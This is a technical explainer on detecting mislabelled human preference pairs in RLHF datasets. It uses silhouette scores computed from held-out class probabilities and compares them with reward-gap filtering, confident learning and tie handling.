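# Screening human preference labels for errors with silhouette scores from held-out class probabilities

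## Preference labels, reward models and the screening idea

Developers of AI assistants train them partly on human judgements. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and record which response they prefer. Each record is a preference pair, and the recorded choice is its label. The developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these pairs. The reward model gives any response a score, and the developers use those scores to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the labels are wrong, and screening means looking for them without paying people to reread the entire dataset. The method examined here does this with a classifier, a model that estimates how probable each possible label is.

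Two pairs from one public dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, show what a screening method has to deal with. In one, the user wants to know how to make a piñata. The response marked "chosen" explains what a piñata is, and the response marked "rejected" explains how to make one. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, came across this pair while running the dataset through their company's error-finding software, and they put the label down to a simple accident. (Their post is a product demonstration and gives no counts, so it says little about how common such accidents are.)

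In the other pair, a user who already has some suggestions for a visit to San Diego asks for more. The chosen response suggests Legoland and the zoo, while the rejected one suggests shopping in North Park and craft beer. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* as an example of a subjective question, on which a Lego fan and a keen shopper would choose differently. An annotator might also mark the chosen response down because the assistant had just mentioned the zoo.

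A classifier could easily give the opposite label a high probability in both cases. That would reveal a mistake in the piñata label, but in the San Diego label it would only show that the annotator had a minority preference. How well can a score based on that probability find mistaken labels, and what happens to labels that reflect a minority preference?

### How annotators produce the labels

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a preference dataset as a list of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. These triples can come from quite different annotation methods. An HH-RLHF record holds one rater's choice between two responses. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators judge each pair. Each picks a response or declares a tie, and says whether the preference is slight or significant. In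 HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators instead rate each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the preference comes from subtracting one rating from the other. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which analyses both datasets, treats a HelpSteer2 rating difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

Preference labels depend on the feedback format and on the answers annotators are allowed to give. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings with rankings and found that about 60% of the feedback could yield contradictory preferences depending on the format. The original HH-RLHF annotators had to pick one of the two responses. When three members of Yeh and colleagues' laboratory relabelled 160 of the pairs, they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they settled on "both are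 bad" for a quarter of them. In one of their examples, both responses help the user plan a burglary.

When several people label a pair, developers commonly keep the majority choice and drop the vote count. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that training then treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Dropping the count also makes screening harder, because the count is the most direct sign that people disagreed. The creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally released only aggregated labels, and Zhang and colleagues needed their help to release the individual ones.

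### From labels to a reward model, and on to the assistant

The usual way to fit a reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the probability that a person prefers one response to be the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

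$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that this is logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to both scores changes no probability, because only the difference between them matters. The fitted model is a classifier, since it assigns a probability to each of two possible labels, so methods for finding mislabelled cases in ordinary classification can be applied here.

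The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap $\Delta$ has size $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, so a wrong label has the most influence where the rest of the data contradict it. Suppose the other data have brought the model to a gap of 2 in favour of the better response. If the label agrees, the loss on that pair is 0.13 and the slope 0.12. If the label is reversed, the gap counts as −2, the loss is 2.13 and the slope 0.88, about seven times as steep. A large network can reduce that loss by memorising the pair, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models doing so. The model then gives the wrong label a high probability, which makes it useless for catching that error.

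*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data and fit the reward model. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. In this last step the reward model replaces the annotators, scoring text that no annotator has read. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which applies a similar logistic loss to the language model itself, so a wrong label affects the language model directly.

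How much harm a wrong label does along this route depends on whether it is part of a pattern. If annotators mislabel a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs on which everyone would otherwise agree, the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, about 2.9 at a 5% error rate and 1.4 at 20%. The gap shrinks but keeps the correct sign. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which reward gaps similarly moved towards zero as the share of pairs with swapped labels rose to 30%.

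Labelling errors are worse when they consistently favour the same kind of response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. The piñata pair may also be part of a pattern, because Mauck and Mueller report many more pairs in which the chosen response only describes the subject of the question. With enough of those pairs, a reward model would learn to score descriptions above instructions, and reinforcement learning would then make the language model produce more descriptions.

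Fewer studies measure how label errors affect the trained assistant. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in the reward model's training data (20% of them in their main setting) and compared assistants trained with an ordinary reward model to assistants trained with their own noise-resistant one. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score for the language model Qwen2.5-7B was 0.727 with the ordinary reward model and 0.745 with theirs. On a toxicity benchmark, the scores were 0.217 and 0.268. The comparison has no run with clean labels, so it shows how much their method helped but not how much harm the flipped labels did in total.

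### Labelling errors and genuine disagreement

The piñata label and the San Diego label differ in the reason behind them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses that reason to separate errors from disagreement, and its definitions also work for preference data. A **labelling error** is a label an annotator gave for an invalid reason, such as a slip of the hand or a misread instruction. A label recorded wrongly because of an interface fault also counts. **Genuine disagreement** means different labels for the same item, each with a valid reason. A contested pair is one on which careful annotators would disagree.

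Under these definitions, the number of annotators who agree on a label does not determine whether it is an error. A lone dissenter can have a good reason, and five annotators can all be in error because they misread the same instruction. An HH-RLHF record contains the annotator's choice but no reason for it, so anyone reviewing the label has to guess why the annotator made it.

The guess is sometimes uncertain even for cases that look clear. Yeh and colleagues classify the following pair as a human mistake. A user who has been talking about dates says that board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen response praises board games and offers to help invent one. The rejected response suggests dancing, a beach visit, a hike and cooking together. The rejected response looks better, but the researchers acknowledge that "others" could mean other board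 games. An annotator who read it that way had some reason to prefer the reply that stayed on the subject.

Some labels fit neither description well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer people give without having an opinion, such as a rating of a routine greeting. The forced choice between two burglary plans may be similar. Such a label can be called an error because no valid reason supports it, but reversing it corrects nothing, since the opposite label would be no better supported.

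Much of the literature on label noise calls all of this "noise". Huang and colleagues attribute noise to annotators' fatigue, lack of expertise and "conflicting personal preferences". Pan and colleagues likewise attribute inconsistent labels to both fatigue and subjective standards of interpretation. Using one word for all these causes is harmless in a proof about flipped labels, but it misleads when someone has to decide what to do with a suspicious pair, because correcting a slip improves the data, while "correcting" a minority view removes that view from the data. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined to causes such as underspecified prompts and response style, and they reject the assumption that disagreement is simple noise.

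### The proposal, its assumption and the evidence

The screening proposal is to predict the label of every pair with a model that did not see that label in training, then score how strongly the model's probabilities favour the alternative label over the given one. The final step is to inspect the pairs with the worst scores or treat them in some other way, such as removing them.

The score comes from Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2021), in *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers*. They define the probability of the alternative class (PAC), which for a pair with two possible labels is the probability of the opposite label. They then rescale PAC to a silhouette score between −1 and 1, where 1 means the classifier fully supports the given label. Their aim was to plot classification results informatively, and finding mislabelled cases was one of several uses.

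The proposal assumes that a high probability of the alternative class (PAC) signals a labelling error. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw say only that it may indicate one. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the image labelled "cat" with the highest PAC was a frog, a clear labelling error. But several images labelled "airplane" with high PAC were correctly labelled seaplanes on water, which the network had classified as ships. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw concluded that atypical images caused more of the network's mistakes on this dataset than wrong labels did. The assumption can also fail on preference data when annotators disagree about a pair, because a classifier can correctly predict the majority's choice and so give a valid minority label a high PAC.

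No published study appears to have tested the silhouette score on preference pairs. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw illustrated it on images, tweets and a dataset with mixed features. The case for using it on preferences therefore rests on derivation and on tests of related methods.

The most similar method is reward-gap filtering, which treats the pairs with the lowest reward gap as suspect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the opposite label is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap, so with a single reward model the gap and the PAC rank the pairs identically. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which calls the gap "preference strength", found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest values made the reward model noticeably worse, and that flipping their labels helped. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every label that a reward model contradicted, a quarter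 of those in HH-RLHF, and used the flipped labels as the ground truth for its experiments.

That is fairly good evidence for the ranking and much weaker evidence for the proposal as a whole. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) includes reward-gap filtering in a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods and notes that the filter's reward models are trained on the same dataset they score. *RLTHF* also scored the data it had used for reward-model training, so neither method meets the requirement that the model must not have seen the label. The benefits these studies report are also in the models trained afterwards, which is only indirect evidence that any given flagged label was wrong.

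Confident learning, which compares a classifier's held-out probabilities with a threshold for each class, has the opposite strengths. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied it to ten well-known image, text and audio datasets, and crowdworkers who checked the flagged labels confirmed 51% as errors. However, those labels were ordinary categories, and people presumably disagree less about these than about which of two answers is better. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* is somewhat closer to the subject. It describes a different detection framework, which found that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong in 11 datasets for training harmless models. Those labels concern the safety of a comment or conversation and don't compare two responses.

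Pan and colleagues ran confident learning software on human and AI feedback and reported the share of flagged cases as an "estimated noise ratio". The ratio was 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, another large set of human preferences. Slips alone can hardly explain flags on nearly half of a dataset. The high ratios may arise partly because Pan and colleagues model each response separately. A response can win its comparison and still be a poor answer, so a classifier that sees it alone may contradict a correct label. Disagreement between annotators may explain some of the rest. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested automatic error-detection methods on sentence pairs where valid disagreement and errors occur together, and the methods were substantially worse at picking out the errors than GPT-4 or people were.

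## How the silhouette score of a labelled case is computed

The silhouette score comes from cluster analysis, which groups unlabelled objects by similarity. A clustering algorithm set to find three groups returns three even if the data don't contain three distinct groups, so Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a score for how well each object fits its assigned group. Labelled cases can be checked in much the same way, because a label also assigns a case to a group, and a mislabelled case may fit its group poorly.

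### The original score, from distances

For an object $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Then take each of the other clusters in turn, average the distance from $i$ to its members, and let $b(i)$ be the smallest of these averages. The silhouette is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

Dividing by the larger of the two distances keeps the score between −1 and 1. The score is near 1 when the object is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, about 0 when it lies midway between two clusters, and near −1 when it is much closer to another cluster than to its own.

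Rousseeuw illustrated this with a political science class in Belgium, whose students rated how different twelve countries were from each other on a scale from 1 to 9. An algorithm split the countries into two clusters: China, Cuba, the USSR, Yugoslavia and India in one, and the Western countries with Brazil, Egypt and Zaire in the other. India's average distance was 5.958 to the rest of its own cluster and 5.691 to the other cluster, so its silhouette was (5.691 − 5.958) / 5.958, or −0.04. The United States had the highest score, 0.43.

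Rousseeuw suggests using the score to move objects with negative values to their neighbouring cluster, which resembles flipping a suspicious label. But moving India would only change its score from −0.04 to +0.04. The students found it about as unlike one group as the other, so neither assignment was a mistake. Splitting the countries into three clusters, with India, Brazil and Zaire in one, raised India's score to about 0.17 and the average over all countries from 0.28 to 0.33.

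The distance version works best when clusters are compact and roughly spherical. Rousseeuw also warned that a high average can be misleading. Seven identical objects and one distant outlier, split into two clusters, give an average of 0.88, although the clustering has only isolated the outlier.

### From class probabilities to a score

Many classifiers, including neural networks and decision trees, do not work with distances between cases. They do provide a probability for each class. A neural network computes the probabilities in its last layer. A decision tree sorts cases into end groups called leaves and uses the share of each class among the training cases in the leaf. A random forest, which consists of many trees trained on random parts of the data, uses the share of trees that vote for each class. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw therefore rebuilt the silhouette from probabilities, in four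 steps:

1. Obtain the classifier's probability $\hat p(i,g)$ that case $i$ belongs to class $g$, for every class. These probabilities add up to 1.
2. Leave out the given label $g_i$ and find the highest probability among the remaining classes, $\tilde p(i) = \max_{g \neq g_i} \hat p(i,g)$. The class with this probability is the best alternative.
3. Compute the probability of the alternative class, which compares the best alternative with the given label and ignores all other classes:

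$$\mathrm{PAC}(i) = \frac{\tilde p(i)}{\hat p(i,g_i) + \tilde p(i)}$$

4. Rescale it to the silhouette score, $s(i) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{PAC}(i)$.

Suppose a tweet is labelled "joy", and a classifier gives joy a probability of 0.15, sadness 0.60 and anger 0.25. The best alternative is sadness, so the PAC is 0.60 / (0.15 + 0.60) = 0.80 and the silhouette score is 1 − 2 × 0.80 = −0.60. If the tweet had been labelled "sadness", the best alternative would have been anger, with a PAC of 0.25 / 0.85 = 0.29 and a score of 0.41.

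Substituting the third step into the fourth gives

$$s(i) = \frac{\hat p(i,g_i) - \tilde p(i)}{\hat p(i,g_i) + \tilde p(i)}$$

This formula is close to the 1987 one, but it uses probabilities instead of distances and divides by their sum instead of their maximum. The sign of the score shows only whether the classifier would have predicted the given label, as a list of misclassified cases would. The size of the score also shows how far apart the two probabilities are relative to their sum.

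The score measures the evidence against the given label, and it can be low even when the class probabilities don't point to a particular replacement. If the probabilities for the "joy" tweet were 0.10 for joy and 0.45 each for sadness and anger, the score would be −0.64. That is slightly lower than the −0.60 above, even though sadness and anger are now equally probable. This can't happen when there are only two possible labels, because there is only one alternative.

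Raymaekers and Rousseeuw draw a silhouette plot by grouping the cases by given label and showing each score as a bar, sorted from highest to lowest within each class, so the cases that fit their label worst come last. The average score in a class, called its average silhouette width, shows how well the classifier fits that class, and the overall average can be used to compare classifiers on the same data. Vardakas, Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024) show for clustering that a plain average over all points is sensitive to outliers and to unequal cluster sizes. Unequal class sizes cause the same problem here, because a large class with good scores can keep the overall average high even when a small class has bad ones.

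### Photographs, passengers and tweets

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw tried the score on three public datasets, each with a different kind of classifier.

| Data | Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average silhouette width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 classes | ResNet-56, a neural network | 100% | 94% | 0.87 (test data) |
| Titanic passengers, survived or died | Decision tree | 82% | 78% | 0.44 (training data) |
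| Tweets, 4 emotions | Random forest | 97.6% | 80.8% | 0.79 (training data) |

The widths in the last column are not directly comparable, because the first comes from images the network had not trained on and the other two come from training data. ResNet-56 reproduced the labels of all 50,000 training photographs, so any wrong label among them had a positive score. Screening therefore needs held-out probabilities.

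The network misclassified about 600 of the 10,000 test photographs, so these have negative scores. Many of the scores are close to −1 because the network's probabilities tended to be extreme, so the score alone is little help in deciding which of these images to inspect first. Scores also varied by class, averaging 0.95 for automobiles and below 0.8 for both cats and dogs. The misclassified pictures in the cat class included the mislabelled frog, but others did show cats, including one in a blue container that the network classified as a ship.

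A correct record can get a bad score, as the Titanic data show. The decision tree puts every male passenger in a single leaf, where 19% survived. A man who died therefore has a PAC of 0.19 and a score of 0.62, while a man who survived has a PAC of 0.81 and a score of −0.62. Men made up 65% of the passengers, so male survivors were about 12% of all passengers. They accounted for roughly two thirds of the tree's errors on the training data. A screen that flagged every negative score would flag all of these survivors, though nothing suggests their records are wrong. Among the passengers who died, the highest PACs belonged to a woman and a girl travelling first class, whose deaths were also surprising.

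Some labels looked surprising because the tree could not use age. It gave all males the same probability of survival, but more very young boys survived than that probability implied. When Raymaekers and Rousseeuw plotted the male passengers' PAC against age, it was much higher for these boys. A classifier that lacks a relevant feature can give bad scores to a whole group of correct labels.

On the tweets, a high PAC often marked an emotion that was hard to label. The tweet with the highest PAC in the anger class consisted of the word "testing". The forest had no information about that word and predicted fear, the largest class. "Quinn's short hair makes me sad" had the label "joy", which looks like an error. A complaint about an airline had the label "sadness" and the prediction "fear", but Raymaekers and Rousseeuw thought the right label was probably anger. Replacing the given label with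 the best alternative would therefore probably not have corrected it.

*Class maps for visualizing classification results* (Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2021), from the same research group, provides a closer parallel to human preferences. It describes a classifier trained to sort Amazon book reviews into positive and negative, which got 82% of 2,000 test reviews right. Several of the reviews with a very high PAC contained both praise and criticism. One reviewer liked the author's earlier books but not this one. The labels came from the reviewers' star ratings, so they could accurately record what the reviewers thought even where the wording suggested the opposite.

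Raymaekers and Rousseeuw do not measure how often a case with a high PAC is mislabelled. They chose examples that stood out in the plots. Measuring a detection rate would require checking every case beyond some cutoff, or planting known errors and counting how many the score detects.

### Class maps and farness

A case can have a high PAC because its label is wrong or because the input is unusual. To help tell these apart, Raymaekers and colleagues introduced the class map, which plots the PAC of every case in a class against its farness. Farness is the probability that a random member $x$ of class $g$ lies at most as far from the class as case $i$ does:

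$$\mathrm{farness}(i,g) = P\big[D(x,g) \le D(i,g)\big]$$

A farness of 0.99 from the given class means about 99% of the class's members are at least as close to it as this case is. The distance $D$ depends on the classifier. For a neural network, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw take the network's outputs just before it turns them into probabilities, and measure how far they are from the class average, allowing for the spread of the class. For trees, they use the median distance to the five nearest members of the class, giving more weight to the features that mattered more to the classifier. A case that is far from every class counts as an outlier. *Package 'classmap'* gives a farness of 0.99 as the default cutoff in their R software.

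Raymaekers and Rousseeuw use the maps to draw conclusions about a dataset as a whole. They conclude that atypical images caused most of the errors on CIFAR-10 because, in the maps of classes such as airplanes and cats, images with a high PAC tended to have high farness too. On the Titanic data, high PACs occurred at every level of farness. Passengers with ordinary features had met the less likely fate, and Raymaekers and Rousseeuw attribute the errors mainly to "label noise", meaning randomness in who survived. They also found no link between high PAC and high farness in the tweets, and explain this by the difficulty of deciding on an emotion.

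Raymaekers and colleagues advise checking a case's label when its PAC is high, especially if its farness is also high. The frog among the cats fits this description, as does a product in a set of Swiss sweets that was labelled "pudding" but looked like a small chocolate cake on the shop's website.

A correctly labelled case can have the same high PAC and high farness as a labelling error if it follows a rare style. The same paper gives an example from handwritten digits. Of 6,742 images of the digit 1, the classifier assigned 306 to another digit, and all 306 had high farness. It classified 104 of them as a 2, and most of those had a horizontal line at the bottom, which is a legitimate way to write a 1 but was rare in the data.

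Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Robust discriminant analysis*, suggest plotting a case's distance from its *predicted* class on the horizontal axis instead. They take a high PAC and a small distance as an indication that the case is mislabelled. If the PAC is high and the distance is large, the case is probably an outlier.

In their demonstration, Hubert and colleagues simulated 180 points in two overlapping classes, swapped eight labels and replaced 13 points with outliers. The classifier, which limits the influence of outliers on its fit, disagreed with 22 of the given labels, and both classes had some scores close to −1. At most eight of those 22 can be swapped labels. Nine of the 22 lay far from both classes, and setting them aside leaves 13 cases to search for the eight swapped labels. This is a clear improvement, but the example is artificial and has well-behaved classes,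 and the paper reports no detection rate.

Distance to the predicted class also wouldn't help with the Titanic data. An ordinary male passenger who survived presumably lies close to the men who died, since he resembles them in every recorded feature. His PAC is high and his distance is small, the pattern Hubert and colleagues associate with mislabelling. Farness can help to recognise a strange input, but it doesn't indicate whether an unlikely label on a normal input is an error, a chance outcome or a defensible minority judgement.

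### Filtering with distances between cases

The original silhouette can also screen labels without a classifier. This method treats each class as a cluster, computes $a$ and $b$ from the distances between cases, and flags the cases with the lowest scores as possibly mislabelled. In *Combining Cluster Validation Indices for Detecting Label Noise*, Boeva, Kohstall and colleagues (2018) tested a filter that combines the silhouette with two other measures of how well clusters hold together. One of these, connectivity, penalises a case whose nearest neighbours have different labels. The other is based on the largest gap on the path from a case to the other members of its class, which allows for classes of any shape.

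Boeva and colleagues combined the three measures in three ways: removing a case if it ranked among the worst on any measure, removing it only if it did so on all three, or ranking cases by their median position. They tested ten public datasets and five learning algorithms, with filter settings from 0% to 10%. They filtered only the training data, then compared the accuracy of the resulting classifiers with the accuracy after filtering with the local outlier factor, a standard method for finding isolated points.

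With the filter set to 6% of the whole dataset, the median ranking and the "any measure" rule both beat the local outlier factor baseline, with t-statistics of 4.61 and 2.85 against a critical value of 2.01. The "all measures" rule did not (−0.24), perhaps because it removed too few cases. An earlier paper on the same filter, *Cluster Validation Measures for Label Noise Filtering* (2018), also found the largest gains from combining at least two measures and filtering across the whole dataset. Removing a fixed share from each class works less well in principle, because a class with few doubtful cases then loses some that fit it well.

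These results are weaker support for the silhouette than they appear. Boeva and colleagues did not test it on its own, so its contribution to the combined filter is unknown. Their t-tests treat 50 combinations of dataset and algorithm as independent, although each dataset was used with five algorithms, which probably overstates the significance. As in the studies of reward-gap filtering, they judged the filter by the performance of models trained afterwards, which can improve when a filter discards difficult but correctly labelled cases. In one example, a decision tree's accuracy jumped from 0.13 to about 0.50 as soon as filtering began. They attribute this to the removal of mislabelled cases, but a gain that large from dropping a small part of the data is hard to explain by label errors alone.

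A distance-based filter also needs classes that form clusters in the space where distances are measured. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025) point out that class labels often can't be relied on to match the clusters in a dataset. Where they don't match, correct labels will have low silhouettes. A neural network may provide a more suitable space. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang and Inoue, 2025) compares cases by the features in a network's second-to-last layer. Its method relies on the observation that a mislabelled case is more similar there to its true class than to other classes.

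Choosing a space in which to measure distance is especially hard with preference data. The chosen responses about piñatas and about San Diego have the same label but little else in common, so the distance between their texts would mostly reflect the difference in topic. The probability version avoids this problem because it needs only a classifier to estimate which response in a pair an annotator would prefer.

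## Applying the score to preference pairs and ratings

For a preference pair, the PAC is simply the probability of the opposite label. If the classifier gives the given label a probability of $p$, then

$$\mathrm{PAC} = 1-p, \qquad s = 1 - 2(1-p) = 2p - 1$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ is the logistic function of the reward gap $\Delta$. Substituting it gives

$$s = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1 = \frac{1-e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \tanh(\Delta/2)$$

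where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a reward model scores the response labelled as preferred 1.5 points below the other one. The gap is −1.5, the given label's probability is 0.18, the PAC is 0.82 and the silhouette score is about −0.64.

| Reward gap | Probability of given label | PAC | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.96 |
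| −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.64 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Most real pairs lie in the middle and upper part of this scale. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* averaged each pair's gap over ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) analyze these averages in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, where 83.6% of the pairs have an average gap between −0.6 and 2.94, or a silhouette score between −0.29 and 0.90. In one pair with a score of almost exactly 0, a user wants an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program they are looking for.

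*RE-PO* (2025) describes a pair near the bottom of the scale. The prompt asks for a single number between 1 and 14 and no other text. The chosen response starts with the right number but goes on to a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. RE-PO, a training method that estimates how trustworthy each label is, gave this one a confidence of 0.037. Read as the given label's probability, that is a silhouette score of −0.93. (The model had trained on the same dataset, so this isn't a held-out probability.)

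A pair's silhouette score depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling every reward score keeps the pairs in the same order, but changes the silhouette score of the pair with a gap of −1.5 from −0.64 to −0.91. A cutoff such as −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25 for the given label, therefore has a fixed meaning only if the probabilities are calibrated.

### The same ranking as simpler scores

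Two common scores for finding label errors are self-confidence, which is the given label's probability, and the normalised margin, which is that probability minus the probability of the most likely other class. With two classes, self-confidence is $p$ and the margin is $2p-1$, so the margin equals the silhouette score. Cleanlab, the company whose software Mauck and Mueller used, rescales the margin to run from 0 to 1, which makes it equal to self-confidence when there are two classes.

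All of these scores rise with the reward gap, so with a single model they rank the pairs in the same order. The training loss, $-\log p$, ranks them in reverse. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) split HH-RLHF into "robust" and "non-robust" halves by a reward model's loss. Splitting by that model's silhouette scores would have produced the same halves.

The silhouette score adds a bounded scale and a way to plot the results, but it doesn't help detect errors that the reward gap misses. A mislabelled pair with a large positive reward gap also has a high silhouette score.

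Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) provide a numerical check in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. They ranked the labels in 12 image and tabular datasets by several scores, assumed that the worst-ranked labels (as many as there were wrong labels) were perfectly corrected, and reported the share of errors that remained. On two datasets that have only two classes, ranking by self-confidence and ranking by margin at the end of training left identical shares of errors, 13.57% for credit card fraud and 2.71% for mushrooms.

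### Averaging over several models

The equivalence can fail when several models score each pair. Yeh and Li, for example, train eight reward models with different random seeds and average their gaps. Averaging the probabilities instead can rank the pairs differently:

| | Gaps from two models | Average gap | Probabilities | Average probability | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | −0.8, −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
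| Pair 2 | 1, −4 | −1.5 | 0.73, 0.02 | 0.37 | −0.25 |

By average gap, pair 2 is more suspect. By average probability, pair 1 is. The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so a gap of −8 instead of −4 would barely change a probability but would pull the average gap down by another 2 points. One very confident model can therefore dominate an average of gaps, while its influence on an average of probabilities is limited. (Averaging the silhouette scores is the same as averaging the probabilities here, because $2p-1$ is a straight line in $p$.)

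I know of no reason to expect either averaging margins or averaging probabilities to be better on every dataset. Pickler and colleagues averaged over the stages of one network's training, and on their two-class datasets both methods left the same share of errors. The choice would matter more if separately trained reward models disagree more than successive versions of one network do, which they may.

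### Grouping the scores by annotator or source

Grouping a silhouette plot by given label is of little use for preference pairs. The two classes are "first response preferred" and "second response preferred", so a pair's class depends on the order in which the responses are stored. Swapping them moves the pair to the other class without changing the reward gap, so the plot would mostly show two similar silhouettes.

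The exception is when the stored order is the order in which annotators saw the responses. A difference between the classes could then reveal a habit of favouring the first response. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the classical correction, which multiplies the strength of the first item by a constant. This is equivalent to adding a fixed amount to the first response's reward. A dataset that records only "chosen" and "rejected" lacks the information needed for this check.

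Grouping by annotator, prompt type or data source is more informative, as is plotting PAC against other features of the data. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw plotted it against the age of the Titanic passengers, and they call this a quasi residual plot. They also suggest fitting a regression with PAC as the outcome to see which features are associated with poor scores. For preference data, the features could include the date of annotation or the difference in length between the responses.

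An annotator who clicks at random agrees with the model about half the time, so their average silhouette score is near 0. One who consistently misreads the instruction and marks the worse response gets the negative of the usual average, say −0.40 instead of 0.40. Reversing a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of an annotator's labels multiplies their average by $1-2\varepsilon$, so a 10% error rate lowers an average of 0.40 to 0.32. Harder prompts or less common tastes could also cause a drop of that size. Comparing annotators on the same pairs, as MultiPref's four judgements per pair would allow, removes the difference in prompts but not the difference in tastes.

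### Ties as a third class

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that ties are frequent when people compare chatbots, but the Bradley-Terry model gives them a probability of zero. Developers often drop tied pairs to avoid this problem. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) cite the developers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar responses. If ties are kept, they form a third class, and the scores can then give conflicting results.

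Take three pairs on which the annotator preferred response A:

| | A | Tie | B | Self-confidence | Margin | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Pair 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Pair 3 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.11 |

In pair 1 the best alternative label is "tie", so the PAC is 0.45 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.60 and the silhouette score is −0.20. From most to least suspect, the order of the pairs is 2, 3, 1 by self-confidence; 1, 2, 3 by margin; and 2, 1, 3 by silhouette score. The margin and silhouette orders differ because the silhouette score divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum, so the same difference gives a score further from zero when the sum is smaller.

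A is still more probable than B in pair 1, so the negative score doesn't mean that the annotator chose the worse response, and flipping the label to B would be a mistake. Without the tie option, A's probability would be 0.30 / 0.55, or about 0.55, and the score would be positive, at 0.09.

Davidson's model, a standard extension of Bradley-Terry, shows how general this problem is. It makes the probabilities of A, a tie and B proportional to $1$, $2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}$ and $e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's and $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Excluding ties gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry probabilities, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out. Chen and colleagues set $\nu$ to 1, so two equally good responses tie half the time. The probabilities for such a pair are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and a label of "A preferred" gets a silhouette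 score of −0.33. The score stays negative until A leads by about 1.4 points, even though A is the better response at any smaller lead.

Tie labels have the opposite problem. With $\nu = 1$ their score can never exceed 0.33, so a reasonable tie scores lower than a clear win. Ranking ties and wins separately seems safer. Under Davidson's model with this setting, silhouette, self-confidence, margin and reward gap all rank the wins in the same order, because all three probabilities depend only on the gap. The orders in the table differ because they come from a classifier that can estimate each probability separately.

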